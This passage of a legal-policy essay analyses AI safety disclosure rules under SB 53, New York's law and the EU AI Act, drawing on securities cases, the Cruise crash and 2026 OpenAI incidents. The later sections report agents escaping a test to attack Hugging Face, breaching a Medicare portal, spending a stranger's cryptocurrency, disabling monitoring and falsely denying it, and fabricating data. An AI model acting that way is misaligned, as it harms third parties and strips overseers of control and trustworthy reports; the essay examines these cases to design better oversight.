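The cutoff at 50 people produces some odd results. A 90 percent chance that a model will help someone poison 40 people is outside the definition, while a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths may be inside it, even though the expected number of victims is 36 in the first case and one in the second. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in separate incidents, no single theft would count, although the total would be $2 billion. Any cutoff has such effects, and this one keeps a small office focused on the worst dangers. But the number is a political choice. An earlier version of the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer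 Protection summarized it, required more than 100 victims.

Because "material" is repeated, a developer could also argue that the prohibition doesn't cover misstatements of small risks. Suppose it writes that the chance of a deadly attack is 0.001 percent, when its own experts put it at 0.1 percent. It could argue that even 0.1 percent isn't a "material risk", so the sentence wasn't about catastrophic risk. A court should reject this argument, because a statement that a catastrophe is very unlikely is still a statement about catastrophic risk. The misstatement is also important, since it lowers the estimate of expected deaths from one to 0.01. A drafter could prevent the dispute by applying the prohibition to any statement about whether a model could cause harm on the listed scale, or how likely that harm is. "Materially" would then apply only to the misstatement.

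The Act also excludes risks from information that the public could already get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer might leave out the April successes because its chemists believed a library book contained the same instructions. A developer that relies on this exclusion should have to tell the regulator so and name the source, so that an official can check whether it is as helpful as the model.

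### Fixed triggers or an open standard

Under an open standard such as materiality, the developer alone makes the first decision about whether a finding is important enough to disclose. If it wrongly decides that a finding is unimportant, the official never learns of the finding and cannot challenge the decision. Such a standard can also be hard for honest companies to follow. Brecher's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* criticizes the ruling of the same name for leaving them unsure what they must disclose.

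A fixed trigger removes doubt about whether an event must be reported. Strauss and colleagues describe how the SEC uses both fixed triggers and company judgment in the form on which public companies report significant events, normally within four business days. A company must always report a bankruptcy, but it must report a cyberattack only if it judges the attack to be material. They think the cyberattack rule, backed by strong enforcement, has led to faster and more comparable reports. An open standard may work worse for AI test results, though, because a developer can keep them private indefinitely, while customers or the hackers themselves often reveal a cyberattack.

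Fixed triggers are weak because someone has to choose them in advance. The Court warned in *Basic* that treating any single fact as decisive will cover too much or too little. SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft if the thief has copied the model but not yet used it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this sort of narrowing, to incidents that cause harm, among the changes that legislators made in response to opposition.

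Setting the threshold very low would catch more, but it would also produce the avalanche of trivial information that worried the Court in *TSC*. If a developer sent 20,000 pages of test logs and an official read 100 a day, he would need 200 working days. Still, too little disclosure is worse than too much. An official can demand an index to a mass of records and search them once he has a reason to, but he can't search records the developer withheld. The Food and Drug Administration receives half a million reports a year, which also suggests that an agency can take in many minor facts if they arrive in a standard form.

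So the threshold for giving a regulator information should be lower than the one in *TSC*, but the developer should have to separate the material facts from the rest. It could present them in order of importance in a main report of perhaps 30 pages and put everything else in a searchable annex. A material fact that appeared only in the annex would legally count as undisclosed. Otherwise a developer could hide the April results on page 14,312 and claim it had reported them.

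Some facts should go in the main report even if the developer considers them unimportant. Good candidates are any success in getting weapon instructions from a model, any missing test records and any result over a danger threshold, all of which are easy to recognize. The open standard would cover the rest.

The developer should also keep a list of the safety findings it considered but left out of the main report, with a one-sentence explanation for each. Keeping the list for five years would be sensible, since SB 53 already sets that retention period for information developers redact from published documents. If someone had dismissed the engineer's message about the power grid as "not relevant to chemistry", an official could read that reason in the list and judge it.

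## Safety judgements, good faith and penalties

An official reading our developer's report probably cares most about the sentence "We rate the risk of chemical misuse as low." He could check the claim about 400 attempts against the test logs, but he cannot check this rating the same way, because it is an opinion on which competent experts with the same evidence may disagree. Most of the important claims in a safety report are opinions of this kind, including claims that a safeguard is adequate or that a model is unlikely to escape control. A disclosure law has to catch dishonest opinions without punishing people for being wrong.

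### When an opinion misleads

The main American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to people in nursing homes. In the registration statement for a share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act. Without accusing Omnicare of lying, they argued that its opinion was wrong and that it had left out a warning from one of its lawyers that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability.

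The Court held that an opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market." Her statement is true if she believes it, even if a competitor has just launched a sharper TV without her knowledge. It is false if she knows her TVs are second best. An opinion can also contain a false factual claim. If she adds that her TVs are the sharpest because they use a patented technology, and they don't, that part is false whatever she believes.

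By the same reasoning, our developer's rating would be false if the people who made it privately thought the risk was high. The Court made one exception, for a speaker who thinks he is lying but happens to be right. It reasoned that such a statement rarely hurts anyone and that suits over it would mostly be a nuisance. An AI law should not copy this exception. If a developer's head of safety thinks a risk is high, an official needs to know that, even if later evidence shows she was too pessimistic.

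A sincere opinion can still mislead through what it leaves out. A reader of a formal filing expects the company to have looked into the matter and the opinion to fit what the company knows. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without asking a lawyer, or after its lawyers told it the opposite, it misleads the reader about the basis for its opinion. The more specific the opinion, the more work it implies. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests somebody counted, while "I believe we have enough supply" does not. A developer that puts the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent therefore implies more analysis than one that calls it low.

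Contrary evidence alone does not make an opinion misleading, because readers know that opinions often rest on conflicting facts. In Kagan's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts that it is legal. The company may leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer proves to be right. But the Court did not decide whether Omnicare could likewise leave out its lawyer's warning. It told the lower courts to consider the lawyer's status and expertise, what else Omnicare knew, and the caveats in the filing, which mentioned that several states were suing manufacturers over similar payments.

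The April results are much stronger evidence than one junior employee's doubt. A rating of "low" that leaves out 31 successes in 100 attempts does not fit what the developer knows, unless the developer has equally good evidence for that rating.

Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with part of the ruling. He thought that people who rely on an expert also trust them to decide how much investigation is enough, so a company that honestly considered its inquiry adequate has not misled anyone. The majority answered that a company has special knowledge of its own business, so it is more reasonable to assume its opinions have a sound basis. That answer also applies to AI developers. But lawyers broadly agree on what a legal review involves, and there is much less agreement on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so an official and a developer could honestly disagree about whether 400 attempts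 were enough.

### What a safety judgement should disclose

The Court pointed out that a company can avoid this problem by disclosing the basis for its opinion or by making clear how tentative it is. Section 11 doesn't require companies to do either. The funds had to name a specific fact that Omnicare had left out, which Kagan called "no small task for an investor". It would be just as hard for an official who has never seen the developer's records. An AI law should therefore require four things with every judgement about catastrophic risk: its basis, the strongest evidence against it, any serious disagreement among the staff, and what would change the conclusion. Our developer might then write:

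> We rate the risk of chemical misuse as low, meaning a chance below 0.1 percent that someone uses the model in a chemical attack in the next year. We rely mainly on a filter we added in May. The best evidence against our rating is that in April our testers obtained nerve-agent instructions in 31 of 100 attempts. When we reran those 31 conversations, the filter stopped 30. Two of our seven chemists rate the risk as moderate, because an attacker could keep rewording questions until the filter missed one. We will raise our rating if testers get instructions past the filter within 50 hours of work.

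The official may still think the rating is too low, but he now knows what to ask for, starting with the 50-hour test.

The basis for a safety judgement matters even when everyone agrees on the conclusion, because it affects how long the conclusion will hold. In October 2026 the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards. That conclusion may not hold for the next model, which could be more capable.

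The law should require developers to disclose more about internal disagreement than *Omnicare* does, but not every doubt that anyone has expressed. A reasonable rule would cover employees whose job includes assessing the risk in question and who would rate it differently. The developer would report how many there were and their best argument, without naming them. Managers might respond by pressing people to agree, or people might stop writing down their doubts. To make this less likely, the developer could have each assessor record a rating before the group discusses the evidence.

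Stating in advance what would change the conclusion makes it harder to explain away bad news later. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues audited did this.

Once the law requires these four items, the regulator can fine a developer that omits one, and does not first have to argue about what a reasonable reader would have inferred.

### What California's good-faith exception protects

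California's SB 53 has no special rule for opinions, but its ban on misleading statements exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception weeks before the bill became law. An analysis of the September 5, 2025 version by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the exception among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. New York's amended law has the same exception.

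Suppose a developer never tests its model for chemical weapons, sincerely believes that the model is harmless, and writes that the risk is low. Good faith alone doesn't protect it, because the exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable. Even if the developer was free not to test because SB 53 sets no standard for testing, that wouldn't make the statement reasonable. The developer could have written "We have not tested for this," which would have been true and legal.

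A developer that tested for a risk, but not thoroughly, is a harder case. Suppose its testers made 400 attempts without asking follow-up questions, when most other companies tested the same way. A court might well find its conclusion reasonable. Whether a statement was reasonable may therefore depend on the industry's normal standard, which could be poor. A regulator can raise that standard by publishing the minimum inquiry it expects before a developer calls a risk low.

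It is also unclear how a court would treat knowledge that is spread across a company. If the person who wrote the report acted in good faith but the testers knew about the April results, the developer will say that its statement was honest. But it is hardly reasonable to write about test results without asking the people who ran the tests. The law could settle the question by treating a statement as unreasonable if the developer's own records contradict it, unless a careful search would have missed those records. SB 53 also does not specify who must prove that the good-faith exception applies. The law should require the developer to prove it, since the developer holds the evidence.

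The good-faith exception covers only statements. SB 53 separately penalizes large developers for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own safety frameworks, and good faith is no defence to any of these. The difference could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI launched the model without following its own framework. A reasonable misreading of the framework might excuse a statement that OpenAI had complied, but it would not excuse a failure to comply.

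### How much fault to require

Lawmakers can choose between four common standards of fault. Under a knowledge standard, the developer must have known that its statement was misleading. Under recklessness, it must have seen a serious risk of misleading people and gone ahead anyway. Under negligence, it must have taken less care than a reasonable developer would. Under strict liability, its state of mind doesn't matter. The table applies these standards to four ways the April results might have been left out of the report.

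| What happened | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head of safety knew about the April successes | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| She heard that the April tests had gone badly and chose not to read the results | Arguable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| She didn't think to ask for any results after March | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
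| She asked for everything, but a logging error that no reasonable check would have found hid the successes | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

(The second case is arguable under a knowledge standard because American courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it.)

SB 53 is in effect a negligence rule, because its exception would excuse only the last of these cases. The EU also requires at least negligence, while New York's original law required knowledge. Section 11 makes a company that sells securities strictly liable, even for innocent mistakes, as Kagan noted.

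A knowledge standard is too weak for safety reports. It gives a company a reason to keep bad results away from whoever signs the report. California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened the state's suit against OpenAI, shows why the choice matters. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it had "ignored or missed" signs that its AI agents had escaped the testing environment. Under a knowledge standard, the state would have to prove that OpenAI ignored the signs. Under a negligence standard, it would be enough that OpenAI missed signs that a careful company would have noticed. (The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also reaches business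 practices that break other statutes, so the suit could still make use of SB 53.)

Strict liability avoids arguments about what the developer should have noticed. The developer is also better placed than anyone else to prevent logging errors. But a developer that has already taken every reasonable precaution can reduce its risk of a fine only by writing less. Strict liability also wouldn't solve the problem of mistaken judgements. As *Omnicare* shows, even a strict law punishes a wrong opinion only if the speaker didn't hold it, supported it with a false fact or left out something about its basis.

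Negligence is therefore the best general rule for penalties. The developer with the hidden logging error should have to correct its report promptly but pay no fine. The maximum fine should be much higher for a developer that acted knowingly or recklessly than for one that was only negligent.

### Certification by a named officer

A rule that fines only the company lets each person in it assume that someone else checked. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, senior executives claimed not to have known what was in their companies' accounts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material. They also certify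 that they have set up controls to make sure important information reaches them. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the Act's requirements faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the officer does so willfully.

The evidence on whether signing changed anything is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that investors reacted no differently to companies that certified on time and those that did not, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. But Beverly Hirtle found that the shares of bank holding companies rose when their chief executives certified. Banks, like AI developers, are harder for outsiders to assess than most companies are.

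Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied companies' behavior instead of share prices. They found that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting choices to improve their reported earnings and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. So the Act may have shifted some of the manipulation to decisions that the certificate didn't cover. None of this isolates the effect of the signature, because the Act also changed the rules for auditors, and the scandals had made executives more careful. The threat of prison doesn't always work either. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried for false certification, was acquitted in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

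For AI, the most useful part of the model is the duty to set up controls, because it prevents signers from using their own ignorance as a defence. The certificate should cover specific actions. The head of safety could certify that she had read the whole report, asked every testing team's leader for contrary results, and knew of no omitted fact that would change a competent official's conclusion. Each team leader would give her a similar signed statement. In our example, the person who ran the April tests would then have to report the 31 successes or sign a false statement.

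Neither state requires such a signature. New York's original law came closer, since it required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law replaced the document containing this requirement with a framework modelled on California's, which must describe the company's internal governance.

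People who certify disclosures should face personal penalties only for knowing or reckless falsehoods. If an honest mistake could end a career, the best-qualified people would refuse to sign, and companies would have less knowledgeable people sign instead.

### How large the fines are

In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The bill had allowed $10 million until the amendments that added the good-faith exception. New York made a similar cut. According to Cooley, its maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. (Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.)

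Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99 sets a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems, with smaller maximums for small companies.

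Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it would earn the amount of each fine in the following time:

| Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|
| California, and New York for a first violation: $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York for later violations: $3 million | 23 minutes |
| California's earlier bill: $10 million | 78 minutes |
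| New York's original law, for later violations: $30 million | 3.9 hours |
| EU, Article 101: 3 percent of annual turnover | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

A developer just above the $500 million threshold in the American laws would need about 17 hours to earn $1 million. Relative to revenue, a fine of that size is therefore about 135 times heavier for the smallest company it applies to than for Anthropic.

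The last row of the table overstates the EU's maximum penalty for a fast-growing company, because the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. If a company's annual turnover grew at that pace, the maximum would amount to about 22 hours of its current revenue. A drafter could fix this by applying the percentage to turnover from the previous year or the latest four quarters, whichever is higher.

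Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by misleading the regulator and on its chance of getting caught. Suppose disclosing the April results would delay a release by a week, costing a company of Anthropic's size 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. A $1 million fine would be too small even if the regulator always found out. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected cost of that fine is $200,000, and the fine would have to be $65 million to cancel out the gain.

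These figures leave out the other costs of getting caught, such as lost customers and lawsuits, which could easily exceed any fine. The total fine could also rise if a court counted each misleading sentence as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. A higher chance of detection can also reduce the fine needed to deter offenders. If the regulator caught four in five offenders instead of one in five, a fine of about $16 million would cancel out the same gain.

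### The case against heavier fines

In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called even $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. Their worry about paperwork has some basis, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover missing or incomplete documents. But the penalty depends on severity and $1 million is the maximum, so a court could impose far less for a missing date. At least one developer, Anthropic, supported the bill and listed accountability through monetary penalties among its features.

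A better argument is that heavy fines could make reports less informative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies to draw on. If one badly phrased judgement could cost a developer $2 billion, its lawyers would remove every judgement that the law didn't require. Omnicare made a similar prediction about what companies would tell investors, and the Court dismissed it because companies that want to sell shares have good reason to keep talking. The Court's reply doesn't work here, since a developer has little to gain by telling a regulator about a danger. So heavy fines are safe only if the law also requires developers to report their judgements, along with the four items that support them.

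Heavy fines also give companies more reason to go to court. A small regulator might spend years litigating a $500 million penalty, while a developer would probably pay $1 million and correct its report. For a first careless mistake, the smaller fine may therefore get the report corrected sooner.

These arguments support low fines for carelessness, but not for deliberate deception. A reasonable scale would keep something like the present $1 million for negligence and allow up to 3 percent of turnover when the developer knew its report was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. If Anthropic's revenue continued at that quarter's rate for a year, the higher limit would be about $2 billion, more than enough to remove the gain in the example above.

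The 60-day grace period is a bad idea for misleading statements. A developer could leave out the April results, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and correct the report without a fine if someone did. A better rule would waive the fine for a careless error only if the developer reports it before the regulator asks. That would give the head of safety a good reason to keep checking after she had signed.

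## Reporting an incident: Cruise in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026

Unlike a test report, an incident report describes something a model has already done. A company usually has to write one within hours or days, before it knows everything that happened and while journalists are asking who was to blame. One of the best-documented examples of an incident report going wrong involves driverless cars.

### What Cruise told officials

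On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The fullest account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission.

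For the first few hours, Cruise's managers seem not to have known about the dragging. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the taxi moved again. Early news stories blamed the taxi and didn't mention the Nissan, and managers spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a note for reporters stating that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. The people who wrote it didn't know this was false. At 3:45 a.m. a director told colleagues about the dragging on the company's internal chat, and at 6:28 a.m. staff got a link to a 45-second video with footage from nine cameras, one of which showed the dragging.

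More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials later that day. They included some of the people who briefed the mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise planned to play the longer video and let it "speak for itself". The staff assumed that officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. But in three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or to the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

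That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA a written report. The report had to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, but Cruise left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but its next report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission.

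The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24. The department accused Cruise of not disclosing the dragging and said it had learned about it from another agency. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a federal criminal charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors will drop the case after three years if Cruise cooperates, runs a safety compliance program and reports on it annually. Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission in separate settlements.

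### Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Employees pointed out that they had shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport departments, where it played properly, and had discussed the dragging with them.

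Quinn Emanuel reached this conclusion without interviewing any of the officials who attended the meetings, and it could not determine for certain which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge that includes an intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation.

The admission doesn't necessarily contradict the law firm. A company that wants officials to concentrate on the Nissan is trying to influence them, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Companies also sometimes accept a charge to end a case. But if the question of intent is still open after 88 interviews, a small AI office should not have to prove intent before imposing an ordinary fine.

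### Which duties would have caught it

A ban on false statements would probably not have covered the briefings, because there is no sign that the staff said anything untrue. A ban on half-truths fits better, since an official who hears a company describe a crash will assume that the description includes the worst injuries the company's car may have caused. But Cruise could have argued in its defence that it had played the video, or tried to, and that the video contained the missing fact.

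That defence fails for the written report. NHTSA's rules required a written description of what happened after the crash, and Cruise's description didn't mention the dragging. The report was therefore incomplete, whatever anyone at NHTSA inferred from it and even though Cruise sent the video separately.

An AI law should copy this requirement, because the logs of several hundred agents are much harder to understand than a 45-second video. The developer should have to describe the worst event in words.

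A duty to correct would have covered the ten-day report, since by then Cruise could no longer blame haste. Only a duty of candour would clearly have covered everything, including the briefings. Quinn Emanuel came close to recommending a duty of candour when it wrote that regulators "want and need to know all relevant facts" about an accident. It also called Cruise's reliance on the video "fundamentally flawed".

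### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

Cruise at least knew within hours what its car had done. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

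OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It announced the attack on July 21, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

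In another case, agents posted on a disused wiki. OpenAI confirmed it after a press report, and Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying that AI developers had no "clear standard" for reporting misbehavior that doesn't look like a normal security incident. OpenAI promised to write one. On September 16 it published six cases under a new policy. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the policy covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

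By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something on June 26, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. OpenAI discovered this in September.

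In another case from June, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the website, so readers of its report cannot tell whether this was the Medicare breach. There may be good reasons to keep a victim's name out of a public report, but the regulator's copy should include it.

### Why the counts of 19, 27 and 80 don't match

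The California Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reader who compares that figure with the 19 published cases could conclude that OpenAI kept three-quarters of its incidents secret.

The two numbers probably measure different things. OpenAI's 19 are cases of "misalignment", in which a model does something its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. They include attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, which a model can do without leaving its test environment. The 80 are losses of control. The complaint uses that term for agents that escaped or attacked other systems, but does not define it where it gives the figure. Some of the 19 may therefore not be among the 80.

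Xinhua reports a closer comparison from the complaint, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 "such incidents". If the state counted the 27 and the 80 in the same way, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of them at most. The count may have risen from 19 in October to 27 in November because OpenAI published eight more cases, or because the state included disclosures made elsewhere, such as the early signs of trouble OpenAI described in a safety report on its GPT-5.6 model.

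The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, or as 700 if each agent's escape counts separately. A law could settle this by defining an incident as everything that follows from the same failure. It could also require each developer to keep a numbered register of incidents, with the date, the system affected, who had been told and whether the developer had published the case. An official could then compare the register with the public reports and ask about any incidents missing from them.

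### The lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how it tested its models, removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous while it tested them, and not following its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

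It also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation. Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. If that is accurate, the state knows that there were more than 80 incidents but not what happened in most of them. (A register would have been an obvious thing to demand.)

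OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He called OpenAI's response to the attack "extensive and transparent", citing its published reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure policy. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The problem is not unique to OpenAI, as he said, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face attack. But that doesn't show whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately, and in his published reply Pusateri doesn't address the figure of 80 or explain what the company withheld.

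The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and neither Xinhua nor Boone reports any claim under SB 53. The unfair competition law has some advantages for a prosecutor. California's courts have long applied it to true statements that are likely to mislead the public, without requiring proof of intent, and unlike SB 53, it has no good-faith exception.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be at most $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message or each person misled as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger. Bonta is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits from the alleged violations.

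### Which events SB 53 covers

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and it recognizes four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. (This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.)

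Few of the events of 2026 fit these definitions.

| Event | Would SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was apparently far below the $1 billion in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | Probably not, for the same reasons. |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | No. |
| Agents' posts on the disused wiki | Almost certainly not. |
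| Agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring | Possibly, as deception of the developer. |

The developer could therefore lose control of 700 agents without having to tell the state, and this appears to have happened. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI revealed the attack voluntarily.

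The attack may not belong to the fourth kind, because although the agents got around OpenAI's controls, getting out through a technical flaw isn't necessarily deception. A case that OpenAI reported in October fits better. Agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and ABC News reported that one of them then falsely denied it. Even so, OpenAI itself would first decide whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

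OpenAI's written procedures leave it the same discretion. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, staff investigate a possible incident and then assess whether the law requires a report. The framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

The case for a high threshold is that experimental models misbehave constantly. If every disobeyed instruction were reportable, an official would never find the Medicare breach among the reports. A drafter can deal with this by dividing incidents into two groups. Developers would promptly report any case in which a model entered an outside system without permission, escaped its test environment, or disabled or evaded monitoring. They would record everything else in the register and send it to the state every three months. The office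 could handle the prompt reports, since even 80 a year would be fewer than two a week.

### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen the law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. On August 21, 2026, a month after announcing the attack, the company became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. According to Constantin, it wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

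OpenAI's proposal would fix the most obvious gap because it covers incidents that cause no death or injury. But it defines a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, and the Medicare breach probably does. The cryptocurrency payment probably doesn't, since the model took money rather than confidential information. Agents that disable OpenAI's own monitoring don't fit either, because no third party is involved. Yet such attacks may be the best early warning that a developer is losing control. A legislator could accept OpenAI's text and add escapes and attacks on monitoring.

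The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing most bills that year. There is no sign that legislators had acted on it by early December.

### How quickly developers must report

| Rule | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days |
| SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
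| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| NHTSA's rule in the Cruise case | 1 day, with another report after 10 |

The EU's five-day deadline is the most relevant to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it is less certain that the code covers a model still in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki case doesn't fit any of the code's categories well, so the EU's rules have a gap too.

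Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in either company's case. Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed its one-day report. OpenAI's main problem was late discovery, and California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident. The cryptocurrency payment went undiscovered for at least 67 days. If both states' laws had applied and both periods had started on the day of discovery, New York's deadline would have come only 12 days before California's.

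Starting the reporting period earlier would help more. Under the British trigger, it would start once a developer has information that reasonably suggests an incident. An unread alert would count, as would the warning signs that the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI ignored or missed. Developers would then have a reason to read their alerts, and the state might have received a report on the earlier escapes before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

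Seventy-two hours is a sensible deadline for a first report. Cruise's draft note of 12:16 a.m. shows the risk of a much shorter deadline, since the company learned in less than four hours that the note was wrong. If the danger is ongoing, the developer should have to tell both the regulator and the victim within 24 hours. SB 53 does not require developers to tell victims, and the Australian government went months without a chance to check its portal.

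### What the first report, the follow-up and the correction should contain

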